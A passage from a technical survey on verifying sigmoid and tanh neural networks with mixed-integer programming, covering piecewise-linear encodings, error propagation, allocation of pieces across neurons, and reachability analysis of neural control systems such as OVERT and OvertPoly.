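The constant is the height at the first interior breakpoint. The first ReLU continues the function to the left with slope 0.339, and the second continues it to the right with slope 0.842. The last ReLU reduces the slope from 0.842 to 0.339 once z passes 0.765. Schwartz and colleagues give every ReLU its own binary variable, although the first two switch at the same breakpoint and could share one. This form is attractive because it turns the network into a ReLU network with one bounded error variable per neuron, which MILP-based verifiers can handle with little change. Tools based on linear bound propagation would also have to carry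 the error intervals from layer to layer.

The table gives the size of each form for one function with n pieces, not counting sign conditions such as λᵢ ≥ 0. The sizes of the incremental form, the logarithmic form and the form with one binary per piece come from Braun and Burlacu. Those of the two verifier encodings come from counting their constraints, with one binary per max, min or ReLU.

| Form | Binaries | Continuous variables | Constraints | Binaries for 16 pieces |
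|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with SOS2 condition | 0 | n + 1 | 3 and the SOS2 condition | 0 |
| Weights, one binary per piece | n | n + 1 | n + 5 | 16 |
| Incremental | n − 1 | n | 2n + 1 | 15 |
| Logarithmic | log₂ n, rounded up | n + 1 | 2 × binaries + 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ReLUs | n | n | 3n + 1 | 16 |
| Max and min terms | 2n | 2n | 7n | 32 |

An error band adds one continuous variable per neuron. Using separate upper and lower bounds doubles the counts for the max and min terms, but the formulations with weights need only one more equation and a merged list of the two bounds' breakpoints.

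### Sharp formulations

The LP relaxation of a model with SOS2 weights drops the SOS2 condition and any integer restrictions. A formulation is sharp if the pairs (z, ŷ) that its LP relaxation allows are exactly the convex hull of the function's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. No set of linear constraints on z and ŷ alone can be tighter without cutting off part of the graph. The formulations with weights are sharp because the weighted averages of the breakpoints are exactly the points of the hull. Hübner, Gupte and Rebennack (2024), in *Spatial branch-and-bound for nonconvex separable piecewise linear optimization*, note that all the standard MILP models are sharp, including the incremental one.

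Relaxing either of the two verifier encodings can give a region larger than the convex hull. In the example, the highest point of the hull at z = 0 is ŷ = 0.133. If the solver relaxes the three ReLU terms separately, it can set the second well above its true value while leaving the other two at zero, and ŷ can then reach 0.339. Schwartz and colleagues do not claim that their encoding is sharp. The gap is larger with OVERT's tents. At z = 0, the hull of OVERT's upper bound for tanh reaches 0.22, but relaxing every max and min separately allows 0.99, which is more than tanh attains anywhere on the interval. A solver's preprocessing and cutting planes may close some of this gap. A verifier could avoid the problem by passing the same breakpoints to the solver in one of the sharp forms.

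Sharpness concerns one neuron and its pre-activation, so a relaxation can be tighter if its constraints also involve the neuron's inputs. For example, suppose a ReLU has pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, z is 0, and the hull over z allows any output from 0 to 1. The hull over (x₁, x₂, y) allows only the true output, 0, because this input is a corner of the box. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) studies this tighter hull for activation functions with any number of pieces. The hull can require exponentially many constraints. For a ReLU, the number doubles with every nonzero weight. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette therefore add constraints one at a time, when the current solution violates them.

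### Why extra pieces hardly help at the root

If a piecewise-linear function is close to tanh, its convex hull is close to that of tanh, however many pieces it has. Adding pieces therefore cannot make a sharp relaxation much tighter, and the bound at the root, before the solver branches, quickly reaches a limit.

In the toy network with output σ(t) + σ(−t), the pre-activations lie in [−4, 4] and the true maximum is 1. If each sigmoid gets eight pieces, with breakpoints at the whole numbers and an error band of 0.012, the root relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.21. The error band makes this slightly worse than the 1.20 obtained with one straight line above each curve. Even a thousand pieces would give a root bound of 1.20, because that straight line is an edge of the sigmoid's convex hull.

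The pieces start to tighten the bound when the solver branches. Splitting both neurons at t = 0 gives a bound of 1.16. Further splits at t = −2 and t = 2 reduce it to 1.064, which is enough to prove f ≤ 1.1. If the search continues until every remaining subproblem has one piece per neuron, the bound reaches its lowest possible value, 1.023, which is the true maximum plus the two error bands. This partition therefore cannot prove f ≤ 1.02, even though the claim is true.

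A fixed partition determines in advance where the MILP solver can branch. The solver still has to search by branch-and-bound, but it can branch only at the breakpoints the verifier chose. According to Hübner and colleagues, branching on integer variables or SOS2 sets corresponds to specific points in each interval, whereas spatial branching, which divides the range of a continuous variable, can split it anywhere. Spatial branching can therefore reproduce the other kind, but not the reverse. The linear program at each node also keeps the variables for every piece, unless the solver removes those it has ruled out.

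Hübner and colleagues note that only the incremental and SOS2 forms stay sharp after branching. In the incremental form, fixing b₁ cuts the interval at −0.765, and the relaxation on each side is the hull of the remaining pieces. With one binary per piece, setting a₂ = 0 rules out the middle piece, but the relaxation can still average points on the two outer pieces, so it does not tighten at all. The logarithmic form falls in between. Setting c₁ = 0 leaves only the first piece and the right endpoint, yet the relaxation still covers the whole interval. Its upper limit at z = 0 drops from 0.133 to 0, and its lower limit does not change. Huchette and Vielma found the same weakness with four pieces, where fixing a binary to 0 left the relaxation largely unchanged. The logarithmic form thus needs fewer binaries, but its branches tighten the relaxation less, and running times have to be measured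 to see whether it is worth using.

Sidrane and colleagues observed that adding pieces to their piecewise-linear bounds did not immediately make their problems harder to solve. But those bounds described the equations of motion, and most of the difficulty came from the binary variables that encoded the ReLU controller. In a sigmoid or tanh network, every neuron needs piecewise-linear bounds, so the observation is weak evidence that extra pieces add little difficulty there.

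### Valid limits for every variable

The ReLU and max–min encodings rely on constraints like those of Tjeng and colleagues for a ReLU unit. For t = ReLU(z + 0.765), a binary variable w switches two of them on and off:

t ≤ M₁w, t ≤ z + 0.765 + M₂(1 − w).

These are called big-M constraints. When w = 1, the first constraint should have no effect, so M₁ must be at least the largest value of z + 0.765 on this interval, which is 2.336. When w = 0, the second constraint should have no effect, so M₂ must be at least 0.806.

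A constant that is too small makes the verifier unsound. If M₁ were 1.571, the half-width of the interval, t could not exceed 1.571 and z could not exceed 0.806. The model would omit every input that drives z higher, and the solver could then "prove" a claim that fails on those inputs. The inequalities that Schwartz and colleagues print for ReLU(z − zₗ) leave out the shift zₗ and use the half-width as the constant in both places. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, but anyone who restores the shift has to enlarge the constants too. Constants that are too large are safe but loosen the relaxation, because a small fractional w then permits a large t.

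The forms with weights and the incremental form contain no such constants, but they also need valid limits. Their equations for z keep it between the first and last breakpoints, so a pre-activation interval that is too narrow excludes real behaviour, just as an M₁ that is too small does. With any encoding, the verifier therefore needs proven intervals for all neurons before it builds the model. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette use interval arithmetic. Sidrane and colleagues bound the controller's neurons with a method based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, and for everything else reuse the ranges computed while constructing the OVERT bounds.

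### Reading the right number from the solver

While maximising the output, a MILP solver tracks the value of the best solution it has found so far and the dual bound, a value it has proved no solution can exceed. In branch-and-bound, the dual bound is the largest relaxation bound among the open subproblems, or the best solution's value if that is higher. The model's true maximum lies between the two values, which meet only if the solver finishes. Usually it stops earlier, at a time limit or when the difference falls below a tolerance.

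Only the dual bound can prove a claim. Suppose the solver is checking f ≤ 1.1 in the toy network and stops after the first split, with a best solution of 1.023 and a dual bound of 1.16. Every solution it has found satisfies the claim, but the unexplored subproblems might contain one that does not, so the verifier must answer "unknown". Relying on 1.023 instead would have given the right answer in this case, but only by luck. If the best solution's value exceeds c, its input is a candidate counterexample to run through the real network.

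Because the dual bound is valid throughout the search, a search that runs out of time still yields a sound, though looser, bound on the output. Sidrane and colleagues use dual bounds for both the minimum and the maximum of each state variable, so the computed range is slightly too wide and never too narrow. They report that the difference is small in practice, and they present this as a safeguard against finite precision. It covers the solver's stopping tolerance, but the solver computes the dual bound in rounded arithmetic, so a claim that holds by a margin of only a millionth would need a further check.

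## From the error at each neuron to the error at the output

The margin e limits the error at a single neuron, but the claim to be proved is about the network's output. Each neuron passes on the errors it receives and adds its own, so even if every neuron is accurate to within 0.043, the output can be off by several times that.

### How one neuron passes on an error

Schwartz and colleagues bound the output error by working through the network layer by layer. They compare the real network with an approximate one, in which ĝ replaces g at every neuron and every error variable is zero. For a given input, let z be a neuron's pre-activation in the real network and ẑ its pre-activation in the approximate one. The neuron's two outputs then differ by

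|g(z) − ĝ(ẑ)| ≤ |g(ẑ) − ĝ(ẑ)| + |g(z) − g(ẑ)| ≤ e + s·|z − ẑ|,

where s is the steepest slope of g on the pre-activation interval. This interval must contain ẑ as well as z, so the verifier has to allow for the approximation errors when it computes the interval.

The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the j-th of those outputs is off by at most Dⱼ and enters with weight wⱼ, then |z − ẑ| is at most Σ |wⱼ|Dⱼ, and the neuron's own output is off by at most

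D = e + s · Σ |wⱼ|Dⱼ.

The network's inputs have no error, so D equals e in the first hidden layer. Repeating the step up to the output gives a weighted sum of the local errors,

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ Σ Cᵢeᵢ.

The multiplier Cᵢ measures how strongly neuron i can affect the output. It is the sum, over all paths from the neuron to the output, of the product of the absolute weights and steepest slopes along each path. One backward pass through the network computes all the multipliers without listing the paths.

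### A two-layer tanh network

Take two inputs, each in [−π/2, π/2], and four tanh neurons in two layers:

a = tanh(x₁), b = tanh(x₂)

c = tanh(a + 0.5b), d = tanh(a − 0.5b)

f = 2c − d.

Every neuron uses the three-piece approximation of tanh from the previous section, with e = 0.043. The pre-activations of c and d stay within ±1.44 even with the approximation errors included, so the same partition is valid for both layers.

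The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so an error in a neuron's pre-activation does not grow as it passes through the neuron. The errors in a and b can shift the pre-activation of c by up to 0.043 + 0.5 × 0.043 = 0.065. Adding c's own error of 0.043 gives 0.108, and the same holds for d. The output weights are 2 and −1, so the output can be off by up to (2 + 1) × 0.108 = 0.32. The multipliers are 3 for a, 1.5 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d, and their sum gives the same result, 7.5 × 0.043 = 0.32.

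The largest difference that actually occurs between this network and its approximation is about 0.19, near x₁ = 0.07 and x₂ = 1.1.

### Where the bound is loose

Part of the gap arises because the bound ignores signs. An increase in a raises both c and d, but the output subtracts d, so the two effects partly cancel. When both neurons are near their steepest point, an error in a changes the output by about 2 − 1 = 1 times its size, while the bound uses 2 + 1 = 3. For b the two effects add, so the multiplier of 1.5 is realistic.

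The bound also uses the steepest slope everywhere. At π/2 the slope of tanh is only 0.16, so a neuron in its tail passes on little of the error it receives. Simply comparing the curves at z instead of ẑ reduces the bound from 0.32 to 0.29, because it replaces the slope of g with that of ĝ, which never exceeds 0.842.

*ReachNN* (2019), a paper on control systems, bounds the growth of an error across a whole layer by a factor of ‖W‖ for tanh and ‖W‖/4 for the sigmoid, where ‖W‖ is the norm of the layer's weight matrix. It tightens these bounds when the range of pre-activations is known. Rewriting a tanh neuron as a sigmoid doubles both its incoming and its outgoing weights, which cancels the factor of ¼, so this factor does not make sigmoid networks easier to verify.

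The bound gets looser with depth. Suppose every neuron takes input from 100 others through weights of ±0.1. If every neuron in one layer has an error of 0.043, the bound allows a contribution of 0.43 in the next layer and 4.3 in the one after, although two tanh outputs can never differ by more than 2. Such a bound is useless as an estimate of the output error, but the multipliers may still indicate which neurons matter most.

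The MILP gives each neuron a signed error variable and carries it through the actual weights instead of using this bound, so opposing effects cancel. In the example, the true maximum of f is 1.45 and the MILP, solved to optimality, gives 1.58, which is 0.13 too high. The layer-by-layer bound guarantees only that the excess is at most 0.65, because the approximate network could lie about 0.32 above the real one and the error variables could add as much again.

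### Early errors widen later intervals

The weighted sum treats each eᵢ as fixed, but errors in early layers also increase the errors in later layers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *DualApp* with a small sigmoid network that has two inputs and two hidden layers, using one line above and one below each curve. The computed pre-activation intervals are exact in the first hidden layer, but 15% and 21% wider than the true ranges in the second. At the outputs, the computed ranges are 72% wider. For one output, the true range is 0.127 to 0.392, while the computed range is 0.039 to 0.495.

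The lines add error to the values that a neuron passes on, and they also widen the intervals over which the verifier must enclose the next layer's curves. For a fixed number of pieces, the local error grows with the square of the interval's width, so intervals that are 15% and 21% too wide would raise the local errors by about 32% and 48%. An extra piece in an early layer can therefore reduce the output error by more than its multiplier suggests, provided the verifier recomputes the later intervals afterwards.

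### Dividing a budget of pieces

A verifier can afford only so many pieces, because each one adds a binary variable in the sum-of-ReLU encoding. The multipliers show where a piece reduces the bound most. For each neuron i, Bellman's dynamic programme supplies the errors eᵢ(1), eᵢ(2), …, eᵢ(k) for one to k pieces. The verifier then chooses a number of pieces jᵢ for every neuron so as to

minimise Σ Cᵢeᵢ(jᵢ) subject to Σ jᵢ ≤ B,

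where B is the total budget. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem: each neuron offers a group of items, the verifier must pack exactly one from each group, and an item's weight is its number of pieces.

Schwartz and colleagues give a recursion for it. Let M(i, b) be the smallest weighted error achievable for neurons i to N with b pieces left. Then

M(i, b) = min over j of { Cᵢeᵢ(j) + M(i+1, b − j) }.

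M is zero once every neuron has been assigned its pieces and infinite if the pieces exceed the budget. The answer is M(1, B). There are about N × B values to compute, and computing each one means comparing k options, so the algorithm takes O(NBk) time. For a network with 2,784 curves, an average of five pieces per curve and at most seven, that is about 270 million steps.

Schwartz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, by reduction from the ordinary knapsack problem. This matters little here because the hard cases need very large item weights, and these weights run only from 1 to k. A budget above Nk would be pointless, so the recursion never needs more than about N²k² steps. In their experiments, they computed the allocation with an integer-programming solver instead of the recursion.

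In the four-neuron example, the largest error for tanh on [−π/2, π/2] is 0.197 with one piece, 0.043 with three and 0.019 with five. Because the curve is symmetric, two pieces are no better than one, and four are no better than three. With 16 pieces to allocate, equal allocation gives each neuron four, and the fourth does not reduce the error. The knapsack solution gives five each to a and c, which have the largest multipliers, and three each to b and d.

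| Pieces for a, b, c, d | Weighted error | Upper bound on f from the MILP |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 5, 3, 5, 3 (knapsack) | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 1.54 |

The knapsack allocation cuts the weighted error by more than a third but barely changes the MILP's bound. Giving the extra pieces to c and d tightens the bound more, even though the weighted error is larger. At the maximum of f, the solver can choose x₁ so that a takes whatever value is best, and a's approximation error then does not loosen the bound. The weighted sum still includes a's full error at every input. An allocation that minimizes the weighted sum can therefore give a looser verified bound than another allocation.

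### Experiments with learned activation functions

Schwartz and colleagues tested the allocation on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have one learned curve per connection. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed these networks as a more interpretable alternative to ordinary ones. The main comparison of equal and optimised allocation covers networks with 20 to about 22,000 parameters. Equal allocation gives every curve the same number of pieces, from two to seven, and optimised allocation redistributes the same total among the curves.

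The clearest gain came on the largest of these networks, which forecasts the weather from a week of hourly measurements. When each input could vary by 0.01, the width of the computed output range fell from 0.715 to 0.511, a reduction of 29%. On a network that predicts the knee angle of people with prosthetic legs, the width rose from 0.748 to 0.792. The range also widened on a small network trained to multiply two numbers. Schwartz and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they describe their bounds as consistently tighter than those from equal allocation.

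On both networks that lost, the optimised range was wider than the one from plain interval arithmetic, probably because of the fixed error band. Suppose both inputs of the four-neuron network stay within 0.01 of zero. Interval arithmetic on the true curves gives an output range 0.09 wide. The MILP with three pieces per neuron gives 0.48, because every neuron may be off by 0.043 however small the box is. A verifier can prevent this by also constraining each neuron to its exact output range for the current box, which is [g(l), g(u)] for an increasing curve. The MILP's range is then never wider than the one from interval arithmetic.

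Optimising the allocation left the total running time roughly unchanged. This is plausible, since both models have the same number of pieces and hence of binary variables, and solving the MILPs took much longer than computing the allocation. The total number of pieces affects the running time far more. For a network with 53,200 parameters, trained to find the cheapest safe way to run a power grid with 14 nodes, the MILPs hit the limit of 1,000 seconds each for all but the smallest budgets. The network's layer sizes imply 6,656 curves, so even two pieces per curve require more than 13,000 binary variables. It also has 186 outputs, each requiring one MILP for its minimum and one for its maximum. If all 372 MILPs ran to the limit one after another, they would take more than four days.

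An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Abstractions for Verifying Properties of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)* (2026), reverses the knapsack problem by fixing the total error and looking for the fewest pieces. It rounds the errors to multiples of a small constant so that they can serve as whole-number weights. Across 65 networks, the optimised bounds were tighter than those with a fixed number of pieces on 59, equal on 2 and looser on 4. But the gains were small, as no task's average width fell by more than about 5%, and the average for the weather network was 7.08 with both methods. The solver could stop with a gap of 15 or 20% between its best solution and its dual bound, so some of these differences in width may reflect where it stopped.

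### From learned curves to tanh

None of these experiments used sigmoid or tanh networks. The error bound, the recursion and the MILP apply to these networks without change, but the gains may differ in size.

Learned curves differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate. One of the test networks learns a Bessel function that oscillates many times across its input range, while another learned curve may be almost straight, so moving pieces from easy curves to hard ones can save a lot. In a tanh network, all neurons share one curve and differ only in their pre-activation intervals and multipliers. Moving pieces can still help there, because a neuron with the interval [−0.2, 0.2] is nearly linear and needs a single piece, whereas one with [−5, 5] needs several. The savings would have to be measured to see whether they are as large as 29%.

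Running times carry over even less well, because a Kolmogorov–Arnold network has one curve per connection and an ordinary network has one per neuron. With the weather network's layer sizes of 168, 16 and 6, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network has 2,784 curves, while an ordinary network has 16 hidden neurons. The earlier version of the paper also reports results for ordinary networks trained to similar accuracy on the same tasks. For weather, the MILP method took 7 seconds on the ordinary network and 745 seconds on the Kolmogorov–Arnold network with optimised pieces. The ordinary networks also had tighter bounds in 45 of the 65 comparisons. A method that performs poorly on a Kolmogorov–Arnold network may therefore still be practical for a moderate-sized tanh network of the same shape.

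### One abstraction for many queries

The partition, the margins and the allocation depend on the network and the pre-activation intervals, but not on the number c in the claim f(x) ≤ c. A verifier can therefore compute them once for a large box of inputs and reuse them for any claim about inputs inside that box. If the preparation takes P seconds and saves q seconds per query, it reduces the total time after more than P/q queries.

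In the earlier experiments, the optimised method took 745 seconds on the weather network and the unoptimised method took 288. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the extra time on large tasks to the dynamic programming and note that several queries could share it. One of their applications runs a separate analysis for each of the 168 inputs. If the dynamic programming accounts for the whole difference of 457 seconds and is shared across these analyses, it adds less than three seconds to each.

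That application measures how much the output can change when one input shifts by 0.01. The MILP contains two copies of the network and maximises the difference between their outputs. The maximum reached 8.6 °C for the weather network and 23.8° for the prosthetic one. These figures are only upper limits, and probably loose ones, although Schwartz and colleagues read them as changes that the networks can really produce. If each copy has its own error variables, the two outputs can differ in the MILP even when the inputs are identical. In the four-neuron example with both inputs at zero, the two copies could differ by 0.44, while the true difference is zero. To show that a network is this sensitive, one would have to run it on the pair of inputs that the solver found.

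Other verifiers reuse parts of proofs, which is less certain to help. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates for ReLU networks. A template is a box of values at some intermediate layer for which the verifier has already proved the claim. If a new query's values at that layer fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. But checking the fit takes time on every query, and the values often don't fit. An existing template method made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. A fixed partition just requires checking that the new inputs lie in the original box, but it saves only the preparation. The solver still has to search afresh for each query.

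It could also save part of the search. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of branching decisions that the verifier has found to be impossible. A recorded conflict stays valid for a new query if the new query's set of inputs and set of violating outputs are each contained in the old query's. Reusing these conflicts made verification of ReLU networks up to 1.9 times as fast, and they expect the method to extend to other piecewise-linear activations.

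A fixed partition suits this kind of reuse because its binary variables mean the same thing in every query. If a search shows that one neuron cannot be on its third piece while another is on its first, the verifier can skip that combination in later queries in a smaller box. A verifier that chooses its split points during the search may split the same neuron at −0.8 in one query and at −0.3 in the next. It can still reuse a conflict, but it must first check that the new subproblem's intervals lie inside the recorded ones.

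## Fixed bounds in the verification of closed-loop control systems

In a closed-loop control system, the network acts as the controller. At each time step it takes in the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a control, such as a motor torque. The laws of motion then determine the next state, which becomes the network's next input. Verifying the system means proving a claim about many steps, for example that the state never enters an unsafe region or that it reaches a goal region in time.

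One of the test systems of Sidrane and colleagues is an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. With their parameters and a time step of 0.1 seconds, one step is

θ′ = θ + 0.1ω

ω′ = ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8u,

where u is the network's output for (θ, ω). The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.2 radians and ω between 0 and 0.2. The claim is that θ stays above −0.2167 radians, about 12° past upright, for 25 steps. A proof covers this step-by-step model and not the continuous motion that it approximates.

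The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in after t steps. Verifiers usually enclose it in a box, with one interval per state variable. If the box does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set.

### The same bounds for the physics and the controller

Piecewise-linear bounds suit this problem because the physical dynamics are nonlinear too. The pendulum's equation of motion contains a sine, and a tanh controller adds one nonlinear function per neuron. OVERT can bound all of these functions in the same way and combine the bounds in one MILP. It can also chain several time steps by using the state variables from one step as inputs to the next.

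The equations of motion first have to be broken down into functions of one variable. In a simple car model, for example, the position changes by v cos φ, where v is the speed and φ the heading. The product of v and the cosine is neither linear nor a function of one variable, so OVERT uses the identity

v · c = exp(log v + log c).

Logarithms need positive arguments, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each factor to lie between ξ and 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. This adds only linear terms to the equation. Each product therefore adds three curves to the model, two logarithms and an exponential, and each curve needs its own upper and lower bounds.

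### OVERT's loop

To place its breakpoints, OVERT needs an interval for every variable, but the intervals for later steps depend on where the system can go. It therefore works forward in time:

1. Starting from a box that contains the current states, it computes the intervals of all variables and builds piecewise-linear bounds over them.
2. It encodes the bounds and the controller as a MILP, then minimises and maximises each state variable at the next step. The results form the next box.
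3. It rebuilds the bounds over the new box and repeats.
4. At chosen times, it solves MILPs that span all steps since the last such time. They reuse the bounds saved at each step but keep the intermediate states as variables. The loop then continues from the resulting box.

Sidrane and colleagues call the one-step calculation concrete and the multi-step one symbolic. For the pendulum, they ran symbolic calculations at steps 10, 20 and 25. The two state variables require four MILPs per step, so the whole analysis takes 100 MILPs, 12 of which span five or ten steps.

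OVERT keeps the partition fixed during each solve and computes new breakpoints between steps because the intervals have changed. It does not check where the last solution was loose, so the new breakpoints suit the states the system may reach, but not necessarily the claim to be proved.

### How boxes accumulate looseness

Suppose each step of a closed-loop system rotates the state by 45° about the origin, and the system starts in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step, the true reachable set is the same square standing on a corner. The smallest box around it is [−1.41, 1.41] in each direction, which has twice the area. If the verification carries only this box forward, the next step rotates all of it, including corners that the system cannot reach, and the new box is [−2, 2] in each direction. But two rotations of 45° map the original square onto itself, so the true range is [−1, 1]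 again. After eight steps, the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. A MILP that spans two steps avoids it here and returns exactly [−1, 1], because it never replaces the intermediate set with a box.

In the pendulum tests, the concrete boxes were too loose to prove the claim, but a mixture of concrete and symbolic steps proved it. For a controller with two layers of 50 neurons, using the mixture raised the running time from under 4 minutes to just under 12. The benefit depends on the system. In a cruise-control example with 55 steps, the symbolic calculations tightened the sets only modestly.

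The concrete boxes still affect symbolic steps, because OVERT builds the bounds for those steps over the boxes. A box that is too wide makes the curves' intervals too wide, which loosens the bounds. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%, so in their experiments wide boxes mainly increased the number of pieces needed.

### Checking the claim directly

A verifier can also prove safety without computing the final box. It adds the condition that the state is unsafe at step t as a constraint, drops the objective, and runs the solver to find any solution. If no step has a solution, the safety claim holds. This requires one feasibility problem per time step instead of two optimisation problems per state variable, although OVERT still needs the concrete boxes to build its bounds. If the solver finds a solution, the verifier has to simulate the real system from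 that solution's starting state, because the solution may be a false counterexample.

Reachable sets can be used to answer several questions. For the car, Sidrane and colleagues wanted to prove that the controller reaches a goal region within ten steps. The computed sets never touched the region, so the same calculation proved that the car always misses it.

### OVERT's results in 2021

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, which computes reachable sets by passing geometric shapes through the network and the physics, and with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints over the real numbers. They used two problems, the pendulum and TORA, a cart on a spring that is controlled by a rotating mass. The pendulum's controller had two 25-neuron layers, and TORA's had three. Each tool had 12 hours per problem.

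| Problem | OVERT, reachable sets | NNV, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility | dReal, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 steps | 99 s, proved | 483 s, not proved | 77 s, proved | timed out |
| TORA, 15 steps | 232 s, proved | timed out | 79 s, proved | 12,655 s, proved |

On the pendulum, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8. The comparison may understate what NNV could do, since it was built for continuous-time systems and Sidrane and colleagues added the discrete-time support themselves. They also did not divide the starting box into smaller ones, although doing so tightens the results of both tools.

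The choice between reachable sets and feasibility mattered most for the largest TORA controller, which has three layers of 100 neurons. Computing its reachable sets took over 18 hours, while the feasibility version took under 9 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that wide layers make the optimisation problems especially hard, but they did not test this. The number of state variables had less effect. The cruise-control problem has six state variables and 55 steps, yet it took only 1.24 times as long as the pendulum problem with 50-neuron layers, which has two state variables and 25 steps.

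All of these controllers were ReLU networks, which a MILP can represent exactly. Only the system dynamics needed piecewise-linear bounds, and for the pendulum and TORA that meant bounding a single sine per time step. The results are therefore little evidence of how OVERT would perform if every neuron had a curved activation function, such as sigmoid or tanh.

### The tanh controller

Sidrane and colleagues ran one exploratory test with a smooth controller, a pendulum network with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons, which they deliberately made smaller than the ReLU controllers. With symbolic calculations at steps 10 and 20, the computed sets closely matched the convex hull of simulated trajectories. The simulations reach only part of the true set, so a close match is good evidence that the computed sets were tight. But Sidrane and colleagues did not expect the approach to scale as well as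 it does for ReLU networks.

The number of binary variables supports that expectation. A MILP that spans ten steps contains ten copies of the controller, or 250 neurons. ReLU neurons would need at most 250 binaries. With two pieces per stretch, a tanh neuron whose interval straddles zero needs 16 binaries in OVERT's encoding, for a total of up to 4,000. The incremental form with merged breakpoints would reduce this to 1,250, still five times the ReLU maximum.

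A single hidden layer also makes accurate bounds easier to obtain. Within one time step, a tanh neuron's approximation error goes straight to the output rather than through another tanh layer, where it could widen the pre-activation intervals.

### Working backwards from the obstacle

Forward analysis can fail even when its bounds are tight. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle and the controller steers it left or right depending on its exact starting position. Every trajectory is safe, but a single box around both groups of trajectories also contains the obstacle between them.

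Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the obstacle instead. They compute a box containing all states from which the controller would drive the system into the obstacle in one step, then a box containing all states that lead into the first box, and so on. If none of these boxes overlaps the starting set, the system is safe for as many steps as there are boxes.

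For nonlinear physics, the algorithm BReach-MILP uses OVERT's bounds twice per step. It first ignores the network and uses the bounds on the physics and the limits on the control to find a box of states that could reach the target under some permitted control. This box is usually much smaller than the whole operating region, so the algorithm rebuilds the bounds over it, adds the network, and minimises and maximises each state variable again. As in forward analysis, the boxes accumulate error, and symbolic calculations over several steps reduce it.

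Rober and colleagues used the method to prove that a robot with a small ReLU controller avoids an obstacle for nine steps. The backward sets also revealed a flaw in the controller's design. Its heading ran from 0 to 2π, both of which point right. To the right of the obstacle, the training data therefore had headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so it must output π somewhere in between, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. The proof still held because the robot started to the left of the obstacle. With headings from −π to π, the fault would have been on that side. A tanh network is also continuous, so it would have the same problem.

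### Polyhedral enclosures

OVERT's way of rewriting products adds many variables and constraints to each time step. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a tool called OvertPoly, which still uses OVERT to bound each function of one variable but then combines the bounds directly. For v cos φ, the breakpoints for v and for cos φ form a grid in the plane of v and φ. OvertPoly computes an upper and a lower value for the product at each grid point and divides the grid into triangles. The MILP selects one triangle and puts weights on its corners, which extends the convex-combination form from one dimension to two.

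The simplest way to bound a product on a grid cell is interval arithmetic. If v lies between 1 and 1.5 and the cosine between 0.5 and 0.8, the product lies between 0.5 and 1.2 everywhere in the cell. The McCormick envelope gives tighter bounds, using four linear inequalities derived from the ranges of the two factors. At the centre of this cell, where the true product is 0.8125, these inequalities bound it between 0.775 and 0.85. In a five-step test on the car, McCormick envelopes reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% and took about a fifth more time.

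The table compares OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, which Sidrane and colleagues built on OVERT, and with CORA, which propagates sets through the system without a MILP. The last column gives the volume of OvertPoly's final set relative to OVERTVerify's.

| Problem | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | OvertPoly's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% larger |
| Cruise control, 50 steps | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 4.8 s | 1.5% larger |
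| TORA, 20 steps | 562 s | 984 s | not proved | 3.5% larger |
| Car, 50 steps | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | crashed | 59% larger |

OvertPoly thus trades some tightness for speed. CORA was the fastest tool where it succeeded, but its sets were much looser. On the pendulum, its final set was 35 times as large as OVERTVerify's.

OvertPoly's speed gain comes partly from its enclosures and partly from leaving out of each MILP the parts of the system that do not affect the variable being optimised. Without this pruning, OvertPoly took 186 seconds on the cruise-control problem and 2.6 seconds on the pendulum, so the new treatment of products alone would have made it slower than OVERTVerify on both.

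The choice of controller can affect running time more than either improvement does. When Akinwande and colleagues trained new TORA controllers with the same layer sizes, both tools finished in about 2 seconds, down from 562 and 984. The physics had not changed, so the original network's weights must have caused most of the running time.

They also tested a logarithmic encoding, which reduced the time from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. They conclude that the number of binary variables is not the main reason for long solving times. The new encoding also gives each triangle its own weights, which tightens the LP relaxation, so part of the gain may come from the tighter relaxation.

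### From both ends

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use the same enclosures for backward analysis, which they combine with forward analysis. To prove that TORA stays safe for 20 steps, for example, they compute 15 steps forward from the starting set and five steps backward from the unsafe set. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids all the backward sets. Both chains of boxes are shorter than a single 20-step chain, so each accumulates error over fewer steps.

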